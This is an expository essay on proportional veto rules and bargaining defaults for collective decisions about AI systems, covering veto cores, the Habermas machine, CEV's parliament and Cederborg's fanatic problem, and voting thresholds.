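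For vetoes over a single option, Micha and Kizilkaya make the protection weaker further down the ranking, since every option has to appear somewhere in it. Suppose the ten people are ranking ten jobs for a shared cluster. Three people who agree on the worst job can keep it out of the top seven places. If they also agree on the second worst, they can keep that one out of the top four. Even if a group has this protection for each job separately, several jobs it dislikes might still end up near the top together, so Micha and Kizilkaya also define a stronger protection for sets of options.

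*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) considers votes that choose several options at once. Its example is a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Everyone in the department has to follow all ten, whereas people at a buffet can ignore the dishes they dislike. Ensuring that no group strongly objects to too many of the guidelines therefore matters more than ensuring that each group likes some of them.

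Suppose a department will adopt two of five proposals, and a little over half its members prefer both y₁ and y₂ to both x₁ and x₂. Those members can exclude two proposals. If they exclude the fifth proposal and one of the x's, only y₁, y₂ and the other x remain, so the department must adopt at least one of the y's. Under the new definition, the department therefore can't adopt x₁ and x₂ together, though it may adopt one of them.

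A suitable set of options always exists and is easy to find. The department can run a single-winner procedure that always chooses from the core, adopt the winner, remove it from the list, and repeat. Checking whether a given set is suitable is much harder. Aziz and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as both the number of voters and the number of options grow. Checking is manageable if either number is small. For a large group, it is therefore safer to fix a suitable procedure in advance than to let a committee choose the rules and check afterwards whether they respect everyone's veto.

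## Apply group vetoes to what AI systems may say and do

Suppose ten hospitals share a cluster and let a program manage it. They are considering ten actions, such as postponing a research job or moving patient records to a rented machine, and need to decide which ones the program may take without asking anyone. They can permit any number of actions, including all or none, whereas the university department in the last example had to adopt a fixed number of guidelines.

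Dong and colleagues call this problem *collective consent*. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable, and the procedure returns every option the group consents to. Because someone, or the AI system itself, later chooses from this list, each option on it has to be defensible on its own. If a hospital objects to one action, the other voters can't reply that the list also contains a better one, because the system might never choose it.

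### Reasons to leave an option out

Dong and colleagues give three grounds for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available.

To guarantee support, the group can set a threshold, such as half the voters, and permit every option that at least that many accept. Dong and colleagues prove that only threshold rules judge each option separately, treat all voters alike, treat two options alike if every voter is indifferent between them, and never drop an option because one more person accepts it.

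Under a threshold, scattered objections count the same as united ones. Suppose three of the ten hospitals reject action x and three reject action y. Those that reject x barely mind it and agree on nothing else, while those that reject y all rank it last. A majority threshold permits both actions.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt the proportional veto core. Under their *disapproval veto core*, a coalition keeps an option off the list if all its members find it unacceptable and agree on enough better options to block it in the original core. Three hospitals out of ten can therefore still exclude their two worst of ten actions, but only if all three find both unacceptable. A hospital that finds an action acceptable may not help to exclude it just because it prefers others.

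The hospitals can also identify a coalition responsible for each exclusion. Dong and colleagues prove that any rule meeting four conditions must exclude everything that the disapproval veto core excludes. First, the rule identifies the responsible coalitions. Second, it lets a perfectly united minority exclude its proportional share of options. Third, it decides whether a coalition can block an option from the views of that coalition's members alone. Fourth, a coalition that can block an option never loses that power because a member comes to rank more options above that option, or to accept more of the other options.

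As with the original core, Sen's theorem, which Mishra applied to chatbot training, is no obstacle.

### Weighing objections against support

The disapproval veto core can permit an action that nobody accepts. Suppose the ten hospitals have eleven actions to consider. Each hospital ranks a different one of the first ten last and rejects it, while the other nine hospitals accept it. Every hospital also rejects the eleventh action but ranks it second to last. Because there are more actions than hospitals, each hospital can exclude one action on its own. The hospitals therefore exclude the first ten, leaving only the eleventh on the list.

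One remedy is to give every voter more veto power. Dong and colleagues describe the core as a game in which each voter has a budget for buying exclusions. If the designer multiplies the budgets by ω, every option on the list has the support of at least 1 − 1/ω of the voters. Doubling the budgets therefore guarantees each option the support of at least half the voters, but it also doubles the power of every small group.

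The *approval-weighted veto core* avoids most of this side effect by comparing the number of objectors with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. If *a* people accept option *c*, a coalition of *s* people who all reject *c* can exclude it when *s*/*a* is greater than 1 minus the share of options that they all prefer to *c*. An option that nobody accepts is always excluded.

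If more than half the voters reject c, then s/a is above 1 and those voters can exclude c whatever their rankings. Every option on the list therefore has the support of at least half the voters. A small group that objects to a popular option gets only slightly more than its proportional share, because a is then close to n.

Dong and colleagues measure a coalition's veto power by the share of options it can exclude, whatever everyone else says. For ten voters, the rules compare as follows.

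| Size of coalition | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1/9, or 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3/7, or 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 4/6, or 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

With exactly ten actions, three united hospitals can exclude two of them under the disapproval veto core, four under the approval-weighted version, and five with doubled budgets. The 3/7 figure assumes that the other seven hospitals all accept the action. If only five do, the ratio rises to 3/5, and the three objectors need to agree on five better actions instead of six.

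The approval-weighted version also prevents a new objection from putting an excluded action back on the list, which can happen under the disapproval veto core. Suppose three of ten hospitals want to exclude one of seven actions. Under the disapproval veto core, they need to agree on five better actions. If an eleventh hospital joins and also rejects the action, but for different reasons, the original three become a smaller share of the group and need to agree on six. If they can't, the action may return to the list. The approval-weighted version avoids this because the number of hospitals that accept the action hasn't changed.

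In the case with eleven actions, the approval-weighted core leaves the list empty, so the program would have to ask before taking any action. This may suit a program that handles patient records, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who wants weaker minority protection could reasonably permit the ten actions that nine hospitals accept.

### Dominated options can stay on the list

People can block only what they reject, so both cores can include an option even when everyone prefers another. Suppose all ten hospitals would accept postponing research jobs by either an hour or a day, but all prefer an hour. Nobody can block the longer delay, so it stays in both cores, although the original core would have excluded it.

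Dong and colleagues therefore add a step that compares options in pairs. For options c and d, they count the voters who accept c and reject d, plus those who reject both but prefer c. Option c does at least as well as d if this count is no smaller than the count with c and d swapped. The *disapproval Smith set* contains every option that is connected to each of the others by a chain that starts with it and in which each option does at least as well as the next. Chains are needed because majority comparisons can form cycles, as in Condorcet's example.

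When there are options that every voter accepts, the set contains exactly those options, because they never lose a comparison and always beat any option that someone rejects. This step alone gives a minority no veto, so Dong and colleagues apply it to the options that the approval-weighted core leaves. The combination keeps the core's veto power and its guarantee of majority support.

But it doesn't remove the day-long delay, because everyone accepts both delays and the comparison ignores a voter's preferences between options they accept. The designer has to deal with this when the program chooses from the list. If the number of options is finite, the program can always find an entry that no other entry on the list dominates. No option off the list will dominate it either, because none of these rules drops an option while keeping a worse one that it dominates. Anyone who rejects the better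 option also rejects the worse one, and ranks at least as many options above the worse one.

The comparison step may also be too strict for speech. If nobody objects to a bland refusal, it eliminates every useful answer that even one person finds unacceptable. A chatbot that followed such a list might never say anything interesting about a contested topic.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on data that included two sets of real ethical or medical judgments:

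- 319 prompts from *CoVal*, a dataset that Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, built from contested prompts to examine why people prefer one AI response to another. People ranked four responses to each prompt and could flag any as unacceptable.
- 60 kidney-allocation cases, each with 100 randomly generated patients. The voters were 301 survey participants who had said how much weight they gave to eight features of a recipient.

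They also used nine political elections, 600 computer-generated elections, and 60 cases about autonomous vehicles in which 137 countries were the voters. The table shows in how many cases each rule permitted at least one option with the named problem.

| | Under half accept it: prompts | Under half accept it: kidneys | A minority could block it: prompts | A minority could block it: kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
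| Majority threshold | 0 of 319 | 0 of 60 | 50 of 319 | 37 of 60 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted core, then comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Could block it" means that a coalition could exclude the option using no more than the standard veto budgets. The zeros for the approval-weighted core follow from its definition, so only the simpler rules' failure rates are informative. In the typical kidney case, the disapproval veto core permitted a recipient whom only 8% of voters accepted.

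Of the 319 prompts, 175 had at least one response that everyone accepted. In 132 of those 175, the approval-weighted core also permitted a response that someone had rejected. Adding the comparison step removed all such responses. The step was also much more selective elsewhere, leaving close to one patient in a hundred in the kidney cases.

These numbers depend on how Dong and colleagues decided what people accept. For the prompts, they treated every unflagged response as acceptable, although flagging was optional. For the kidneys, no voter said which recipients were acceptable, so they calculated a score for each patient from each voter's weights and counted a positive score as acceptance. The 37 kidney cases therefore show that majority support and minority protection can conflict in a model of people's views, but they are weaker evidence of how often real voters would object.

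The analysis also assumes that people vote truthfully. A hospital that finds an action acceptable but prefers another has a reason to call the first one unacceptable. Under the approval-weighted rule, this adds an objector and removes a supporter. If seven hospitals accept an action and three reject it, one false objection raises the ratio of objectors to supporters from 3/7 to 4/6. Dong and colleagues leave open how well their rules resist such tactics.

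### Choosing among unlimited statements

Unlike the hospitals' ten actions, the things a language model might say are too many to list. Chooi and colleagues study how a large group can choose one statement of common ground when a model can keep writing new ones.

Each statement is weighted by how often the model produces it. A coalition of s people out of n blocks a statement if all its members prefer some set of statements to it and the model produces a statement from that set with probability greater than 1 − s/n + ε. The small allowance ε makes blocking slightly harder. It is needed because when there are infinitely many statements, as with the computing times earlier, every option can be dominated. With this allowance, the model always has a probability of at least ε of producing an unblocked statement.

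Their algorithm for finding one is a random version of voting by veto.

1. Ask the model for a large number of statements.
2. Pick a person at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
3. Remove that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, allowing the same person to come up again, until only one statement is left.

The number of statements and the number of strikes both grow roughly as 1/ε², so halving the allowance requires about four times as many of each. Neither number depends on the size of the population. Although a large population has an enormous number of possible coalitions, the sample needs to represent only one coalition that can block it for each sampled statement that should lose.

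Chooi and colleagues also prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples. Suppose a model writes only two statements, and half the population prefers each. If the model writes one slightly more often, that statement should win, because its supporters can block the other. Identifying it takes about as many samples as detecting a slight bias in a coin.

The guarantee relies on a large number of statements. For an allowance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800. Around 30 would almost certainly include a suitable one, but the group wouldn't know which. Nobody can pick their least favorite of 10,800 statements, and if people compare two at a time, the procedure needs about 58 million comparisons. A real group would have to accept a weaker guarantee or let a model predict most of the answers.

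### Whoever sets the generator sets the vetoes

A group's power to exclude statements it dislikes depends on the model's distribution over statements. Suppose 30% of residents near a proposed data center dislike every statement that praises it, and rank those statements in the same order. If 25% of the model's statements praise the center, these residents all prefer the other 75%. That is more than the 70% they need, so they can block all praise. If someone rewrites the prompt so that half the statements praise the center, the same residents, with the same opinions, can block only the 30% of statements they like least, so they can no longer exclude all the praise.

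The group therefore needs to agree on the generator before anyone votes. Chooi and colleagues suggest a neutral language model, or a procedure that picks a random member of the group and has the model write from that person's point of view. The second method bases the distribution on the group's members, although they still have to trust the model to represent them accurately.

Another option is to weight each statement in proportion to its total value to the group. This makes highly valued statements harder to veto, but it can remove a minority's protection. Suppose 55 people value only statement a, and the other 45 value every statement except a. Statement a then has 55% of the weight, so the 45 can't block it, and the 55 can block everything else. If ten statements had equal weight instead, the 45 could block a, because they all prefer the other nine.

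### Comparison with the Habermas machine

The Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the best-known system for writing statements of common ground. Tessler and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People submit their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts group statements and revises them in response to criticism. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% preferred them.

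As Chooi and colleagues explain, the machine holds two rounds of voting. In the first, a language model writes 16 statements, another model predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and the predicted rankings decide a winner. The process runs four times, and then the members themselves rank the four winners. Both rounds use the Schulze rule, which selects an option that would beat every other in a majority vote, if one exists.

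This lets a slight majority override a minority. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but only on average across their experiments. They chose the Schulze rule because exact copies of a statement can't change the result. Chooi and colleagues reply that this protection is fragile, since similar statements can still affect the result.

To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write 100 statements on each of six topics. They gave each rule only 20 voters' rankings of 20 statements. They then calculated the smallest allowance, ε, that would prevent any coalition in the full group from blocking the chosen statement, so a lower ε is better. The table gives the average ε, in percentage points, for abortion, the topic on which most methods did worst.

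| How the statement was chosen | Mixed group | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda score | 0.75 | – |
| Schulze rule | 1.08 | – |
| Most first choices | 8.65 | – |
| At random | 6.09 | 17.51 |
| Written by a model told only the topic | 1.03 | 27.75 |
| Written by a model given 20 voters' backgrounds | 0.30 | 10.65 |

Veto by consumption, which always chooses from the core of the rankings it is given, performed best in these tests, but the Schulze rule, which the Habermas machine uses, was only about one percentage point worse. The tests therefore don't show that the Habermas machine's rule usually treats minorities badly. The reason to replace it is that a veto rule guarantees minorities protection even in unusual cases, such as when a slight majority favors an insulting statement.

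The results for language models are more worrying. A model given only the topic wrote good common-ground statements for a mixed group, but its statements on abortion were worse for conservatives than random ones. Giving it the backgrounds of 20 voters helped, though not nearly enough to match an actual vote. The voters were simulated, so real conservatives might react differently.

### Can a prediction stand in for consent?

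In the Habermas machine, predicted votes eliminate 60 of the 64 original statements before any member of the group sees them. A practical reason for this is to limit the participants' work. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, notes that existing AI mediators save work for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues.

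However, even if a model correctly predicts that a patient would let researchers use their records, the patient hasn't consented. They may care about being asked, like the children who would rather divide the cake themselves than receive equal slices. Gibbard's rule for waiving rights has the same weakness.

The Habermas machine predicts which statements people will endorse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the common ground the machine looks for consists of propositions people accept for the purposes of conversation, without necessarily believing them. Someone could accept "we all want reliable electricity" as a starting point and still refuse a data center. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the critic Volpe's further objection that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason and speak for themselves.

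Predictions are also least reliable where a veto matters most. Suppose ten people each hold a veto, and a model has a 95% chance of judging each of them correctly. If its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of misjudging at least one person. The errors probably won't be independent, since the model is likely to have less data about people with unusual views, who are also the most likely to object.

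Accurate predictions can still produce a majoritarian result if the designer combines them badly. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that score options by a fixed set of weights, as a program ranking kidney patients might. An obvious way to combine people's preferences is to average their weights. If 60% of people want almost exactly the opposite of what the other 40% want, the average points in nearly the same direction as the majority's weights, so the system sides with the majority in almost every comparison.

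Baharav and colleagues propose an *angular mean*, which treats each person's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. In this example, the two groups' directions are about 180 degrees apart, and the mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 from the minority's. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, the system's choices match the majority's in 60% of comparisons and the minority's in 40%. On three real datasets, people's weights were so similar that every method gave each person a proportional share, and the methods' results differed only when Baharav and colleagues selected people who disagreed more.

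A minority that gets its preference in a proportional share of comparisons still doesn't have a veto, because it can't choose which comparisons those are. It might win many trivial ones and lose the few it cares about.

It is probably safest to use predictions to decide what to ask people. A predicted objection could be enough to hold an action back, but predicted agreement would only be a reason to put the action to a vote. The designer could also show people a random sample of the statements the predictions eliminated, to check whether anyone wants them.

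People may object to AI facilitation itself. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. If skeptics stay away, a procedure that protects every participant will still miss some of the people most likely to object. Participants also need to know enough to decide. A sample description of the Habermas machine in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it does nothing to inform participants, so organizers need another way to inform them.

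### Where in development people should decide

When an AI system has to act too quickly to consult people, they have to agree on its limits beforehand. For example, a program that manages an electricity grid can't hold a vote during a sudden shortage. Bachmann and colleagues go through the development of an AI system and identify points at which the people it affects could decide on such limits.

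| Stage | What people could decide | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing a use | Whether to build the system, and which tests it must pass | A vote to select the tests; medians for the pass marks |
| Collecting data | How much of each kind of data to use, and what to exclude | Rules for dividing a total into shares |
| Labeling data | What to do when labelers disagree | A vote, or keeping the full range of labels |
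| Choosing a design | How to balance accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation | A vote on the design, or a veto core to rule some out |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles the system should follow | A vote to select a set of principles |
| Deployment | Whether the system has passed its tests | An explicit group decision |
| Use | Which information sources and principles apply | Rules that people set in advance |

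The authorization stage gives people the most power to refuse, because they can decide that no AI system should do the job. Bachmann and colleagues want a separate authorization for each new use. Accepting a model for scheduling computing jobs doesn't mean accepting the same model for choosing kidney recipients.

Their method for setting pass marks doesn't give anyone a veto, though. Suppose five groups each name the largest gap they would accept between men's and women's rejection rates in software that filters job applications, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points. The limit is the median, 3. The group that said 1 gains nothing by saying 0, so the method discourages exaggeration. But a system with a gap of 3 points can go ahead even though two of the five groups find it unacceptable. If each group had a veto, the limit would be 1 point, and any group could stop the project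 by demanding a gap of zero.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest the veto core only for ruling out designs. It seems at least as useful at the authorization and fine-tuning stages, where people are more likely to know what they object to. A rule like the approval-weighted core could produce a list of permitted uses or principles, from which developers could then choose on technical grounds.

They also consider fairness over many decisions. Suppose a chatbot recommends degree courses to school students and keeps leaving out a university that teaches the subject they ask about. This pattern is unfair even if each answer is defensible on its own. One possible standard is that a group making up x% of the people affected should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. A list of permitted answers can't ensure this, because the system could give the same one every time.

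Bachmann and colleagues did not test their conceptual proposal on a real project. They leave open who counts as affected at each stage and how to consult people who aren't experts. They also warn that developers can use technical requirements as an excuse to ignore public opinion, particularly when choosing a design.

Current practice gives the public much less power than a group veto would. In 2025, OpenAI asked people what they thought of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others, and set some aside because of its principles or because they weren't feasible. Participants could not block a rule that the company wanted to keep.

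## Choose the default outcome and limit hold-outs

A veto is worth whatever its holder gets by using it. If hospital A blocks a plan and ends up with something worse, it has gained nothing from the veto, and the other parties will bargain with that in mind. If every veto leads to the same default, at least one efficient option always remains, but the choice of default largely determines who does well out of the agreement.

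### How the default changes the bargain

Suppose two hospitals can earn $12,000 from a joint project on their cluster, but only if both agree on how to divide the money. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution is a standard way to predict the division. When the parties can pay each other freely, it gives each of them its default payoff plus half the gain from agreeing. In thousands of dollars:

| Default | A's default | B's default | Gain from agreeing | A ends with | B ends with |
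|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster stays idle | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| A uses the cluster alone | 8 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Both pay a penalty | −2 | −10 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

The penalty would hurt A, but it is as useful to A as having the cluster to itself, because it would hurt B much more. If the default payoffs are a and b, A ends up with (12 + a − b)/2, so only the difference between them matters. A party that can choose the default therefore gains by choosing one that hurts the other side more than it hurts itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the games behind several standard solutions in a similar way, with the parties split into two coalitions that each try to maximize their own total minus the other's.

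A default that is bad for most people gives bargaining power to those who would lose least from it. Suppose ten hospitals must all approve a new contract for a cluster, and without one the cluster shuts down. Nine hospitals would lose 10 each, and the tenth, which hardly uses the cluster, would lose 1. Signing saves them 91 in total, or 9.1 each if they share the gain equally. To equalize the gains, each of the other nine pays the tenth hospital 0.9, so it receives 8.1 on top of the 1 it saves. Before choosing a default, a designer should ask who would lose least if the talks failed.

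A designer can sometimes make a default less destructive without changing the division. If the designer reduces both penalties in the table by 4, A's default becomes 2 and B's becomes −6. The difference is still 8, so the hospitals still divide the money 10 to 2, but a breakdown does less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, is working on changes of this general kind, called *safe Pareto improvements*. They leave every party better off whatever bargaining strategies the parties began with, and they don't shift bargaining power. The Center warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule out such changes. A change of this kind also wouldn't address B's real complaint, which is that it gets only 2.

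### Should blocking take less agreement than acting?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for an AI that would act on behalf of all humanity, raises the problem of defaults in an extreme form. It suggests that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would predict these "extrapolated" wishes and act where they strongly agree. A firm preference held by 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote.

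Yudkowsky thought preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. The AI should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose the AI predicts with 80% probability that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

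Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdrew this. He worried that rules favoring "no" might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one, because a large change would need "unrealistic unanimity." Compromise may be a good way to write ordinary rules, but people who must decide by compromise may never agree to stop using it. He therefore removed the asymmetry from the AI's essential starting design, unless it could be included without causing this inertia.

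Defaulting to "no" is cautious only when doing nothing is safe. If a program that manages a hospital's electricity must get broad agreement before cutting power to research machines, a few objectors could leave intensive care without power during a shortage.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, limits the problem by having the AI leave alone whatever people don't agree on. If nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and stay out of the second. This works for pizza because people can each order their own, but it doesn't settle a dispute over something they have to share.

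### A bargaining rule that rewards malice

For shared decisions, the Arbital entry draws on a "parliament" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a person torn between moral theories. In the version for humanity, every person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI should do. They must act as if a lottery would decide the result, so that a proposal with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning, although no lottery takes place. This is meant to give a majority some reason to bargain with a minority, but it also means that the delegates bargain as if the default, should they fail to agree, were a decision by a randomly chosen dictator.

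*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows what can go wrong if a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic whom the AI should hurt as much as possible.

1. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer, since they believe this gives it some chance of happening.
2. The other delegates fear that chance, because a powerful AI could invent something extremely bad.
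3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. The others therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, which is terrible but better for them than the lottery.

Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note on Arbital and gave a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics. Everyone else wants the same good outcome, which they each value at 1, and they value the AI doing nothing at 0. The lottery's expected value for them depends on how bad the fanatics' favorite outcome is.

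| Value of the fanatics' favorite outcome to everyone else | What everyone else expects from the lottery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

At −100, everyone else would rather get nothing than face the lottery, so the fanatics can demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. At −1,000, the others would even accept an outcome that hurts them. These are the worst deals the others would accept, and good negotiators might get better ones. But the more harm the fanatics want to do, the weaker everyone else's position becomes.

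Detecting bluffs would not help, because the fanatics are not bluffing. The problem can also arise without anyone ending up hurt. In a milder example from the discussion of Cederborg's post on the Alignment Forum, a man wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in exchange for extra resources, and he gets more the more hateful he is. Cederborg also compares two animal-rights activists, one who only wants animals not to suffer and one who also wants meat-eaters punished. The second would have far more influence in the parliament, even though nobody could tell the two apart in a debate.

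### Influence over preferences about oneself

Cederborg traces the problem to the way the AI adopts preferences about people. An ordinary person, whom Cederborg calls Steve, has almost no say over which preferences about him the AI adopts, because billions of others outvote him. Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone else gets the same protection. This rule excludes the fanatics' wish to punish heretics before the bargaining starts, so the other delegates no longer have to fear it.

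This differs from Sen's proposal, in which people set aside their own preferences about other people's affairs.

The exception for well-being looks like a weak point. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading would exclude the threat, but someone has to supply that reading. It is also hard to say which preferences are "about" Steve. A company that wants a whole river for its data center may have no preferences about the people downstream, who would still lose their water. Cederborg accepts that it is often unclear whether a design gives people this kind of influence, and treats it as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

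Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, explains why some simpler repairs don't work.

- **Dropping the lottery.** If votes simply decide, a united majority of 51% that would mildly enjoy hurting the other 49% gets its way. Cederborg notes that human majorities are usually restrained by the cost of oppressing people, such as the risk of civil war, and that a powerful AI could remove that cost.
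- **Adding up preferences on a common scale.** One method rescales everyone's values so that they have the same variance. Suppose there are a million options, and Bob gives one of them a value of 1 and the rest 0. After rescaling, Bob's favorite stands 1,000 units above everything else. Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 units between them, so Bob can outvote nearly 500 such people.
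- **Allowing only Pareto improvements.** Cederborg argues that in a group of billions, anything the AI does, including nothing, makes things worse for somebody, so the delegates would have no options to vote on.

The last argument seems too strong. If the default is that the AI does nothing, doing nothing leaves no one worse off than the default, so at least one option is always permissible, though it may be the only one. One commenter also pointed out that a larger share can sometimes win a hostile person's consent. Suppose a machine can make 20 cakes for nine ordinary people and one fanatic, who resents each cake the others get as much as he enjoys one of his own. Giving him 11 cakes and the others one each leaves everybody better off. But the fanatic then gets more than half the cakes, so a harmless default reduces the reward for malice without removing it.

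### The replies

One reply in the LessWrong discussion of Cederborg's post argued that such fanatics are rare, that probably nobody would still favor eternal torture after enough reflection, and that designers could exclude anyone who did. Cederborg answered that the parliament always gives the largest bonus to whoever most wants to hurt others, whatever population the AI serves. That is true, but the size of the bonus depends heavily on the fanatics' share of the population. If the fanatics in the table were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, their favorite outcome would have to be about a million times as bad as the good outcome is good before everyone else would settle for getting nothing.

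Another reader objected that people's values are bounded, so beyond some point an outcome can't get much worse for them. The lesser punishment would then be nearly as bad as the maximum, and the others would have no reason to accept it. Cederborg replied that a sufficiently clever AI could always think of something far worse than the lesser punishment. Who is right depends on how bad the worst possible outcome is compared with the best, which nobody knows how to measure.

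The same reader proposed forbidding any outcome that contains someone who doesn't consent to being there. Cederborg thought this would prevent some bad outcomes but would still give Steve no say over which preferences about him the AI adopts. But the proposal may protect people better than Cederborg's remedy, which only filters what goes into the bargaining. It gives people a veto over outcomes, and it would seem to cover any new minds that the AI created in order to hurt them.

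Another reply on LessWrong pointed out that people negotiate only if they expect to do better than they would without a deal, and that powerful states may be able to get what they want by force. If somebody can ignore a procedure, the default written into it doesn't determine what happens without a deal. Cederborg agreed that governments would be unlikely to accept the parliament now that its flaw is known.

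Yudkowsky's safeguard against a bad result is a veto with a planned series of defaults. As Arbital describes it, the AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would lead it to do. It then predicts whether the people who contributed to the project would accept this, with no power to amend it. If they would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. If they would reject that too, the AI shuts down.

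The AI also has to remove from the contributors' predicted judgment any thought that the next default might suit them better, so that they veto a result only because it is too horrible to allow. This would keep the default from influencing vetoes, but it depends on editing the voters' motives, and real hospitals will know what they get if they refuse.

### How many people should have to agree?

If even one refusal triggers the default, the party that minds the default least has a lot of power. The designer can reduce that power by requiring fewer approvals. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give the standard account of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They consider a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. That person faces two kinds of cost. *External costs* are what they expect to lose when others decide against them.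 These fall as the rule requires more approvals, and reach zero under unanimity because the person can always refuse. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to approve. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two.

Suppose ten hospitals vote on proposals, and each hospital that opposes a proposal loses 20 if it passes. If a proposal passes with exactly k approvals, a hospital has a (10 − k)/10 chance of being among the opponents. Assume also that each hospital loses k²/5 in the process of getting k approvals.

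| Approvals needed | Decision cost | Total cost if an opponent loses 20 | Total cost if an opponent loses 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | **15.0** | 21.0 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 16.8 | **19.2** |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Five approvals are best for the milder proposals and eight for the more harmful ones. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a simple majority has no special status, and that a group should use different thresholds for different kinds of decision. The hospitals might let any five of them schedule maintenance but require eight to give a new model access to patient records.

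Reaching a decision can become extremely difficult when one person can block it. From the mid-17th century, a single deputy in the parliament of Poland-Lithuania could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. Foreign governments that wanted to keep the country weak needed to bribe only one deputy. The constitution of 1791 abolished this veto.

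The account is less convincing when the default is itself harmful. Requiring unanimity lets you block proposals that would harm you, but it doesn't protect you from harm that others are already doing. A high threshold therefore has little downside only for people who can live with the default. If one hospital's jobs are overheating the cluster and stopping them takes ten approvals, that hospital can go on damaging everyone else's machines.

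### When nobody knows what the others would accept

Reaching a decision would take little time or effort if everyone knew what everyone else would accept. But a hospital that would pay $900 for a block of computing time has a reason to say it would pay only $500. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) showed that this incentive can cause any voluntary procedure to miss deals that would benefit both sides.

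Suppose hospital A owns a block and hospital B might buy it. Each knows only its own value for the block, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Either may refuse to trade, and A then keeps the block. Ideally, they would trade whenever B values the block more than A does.

A procedure could make both A and B honest by charging B the value that A states and paying A the value that B states, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. But then A receives more than B pays every time they trade. The shortfall averages 1/6, equal to the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can be efficient and voluntary without an outside subsidy either.

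The best procedure without a subsidy trades only when B's value exceeds A's by at least 1/4. The hospitals then trade in 9/32 of cases instead of half. They still get 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

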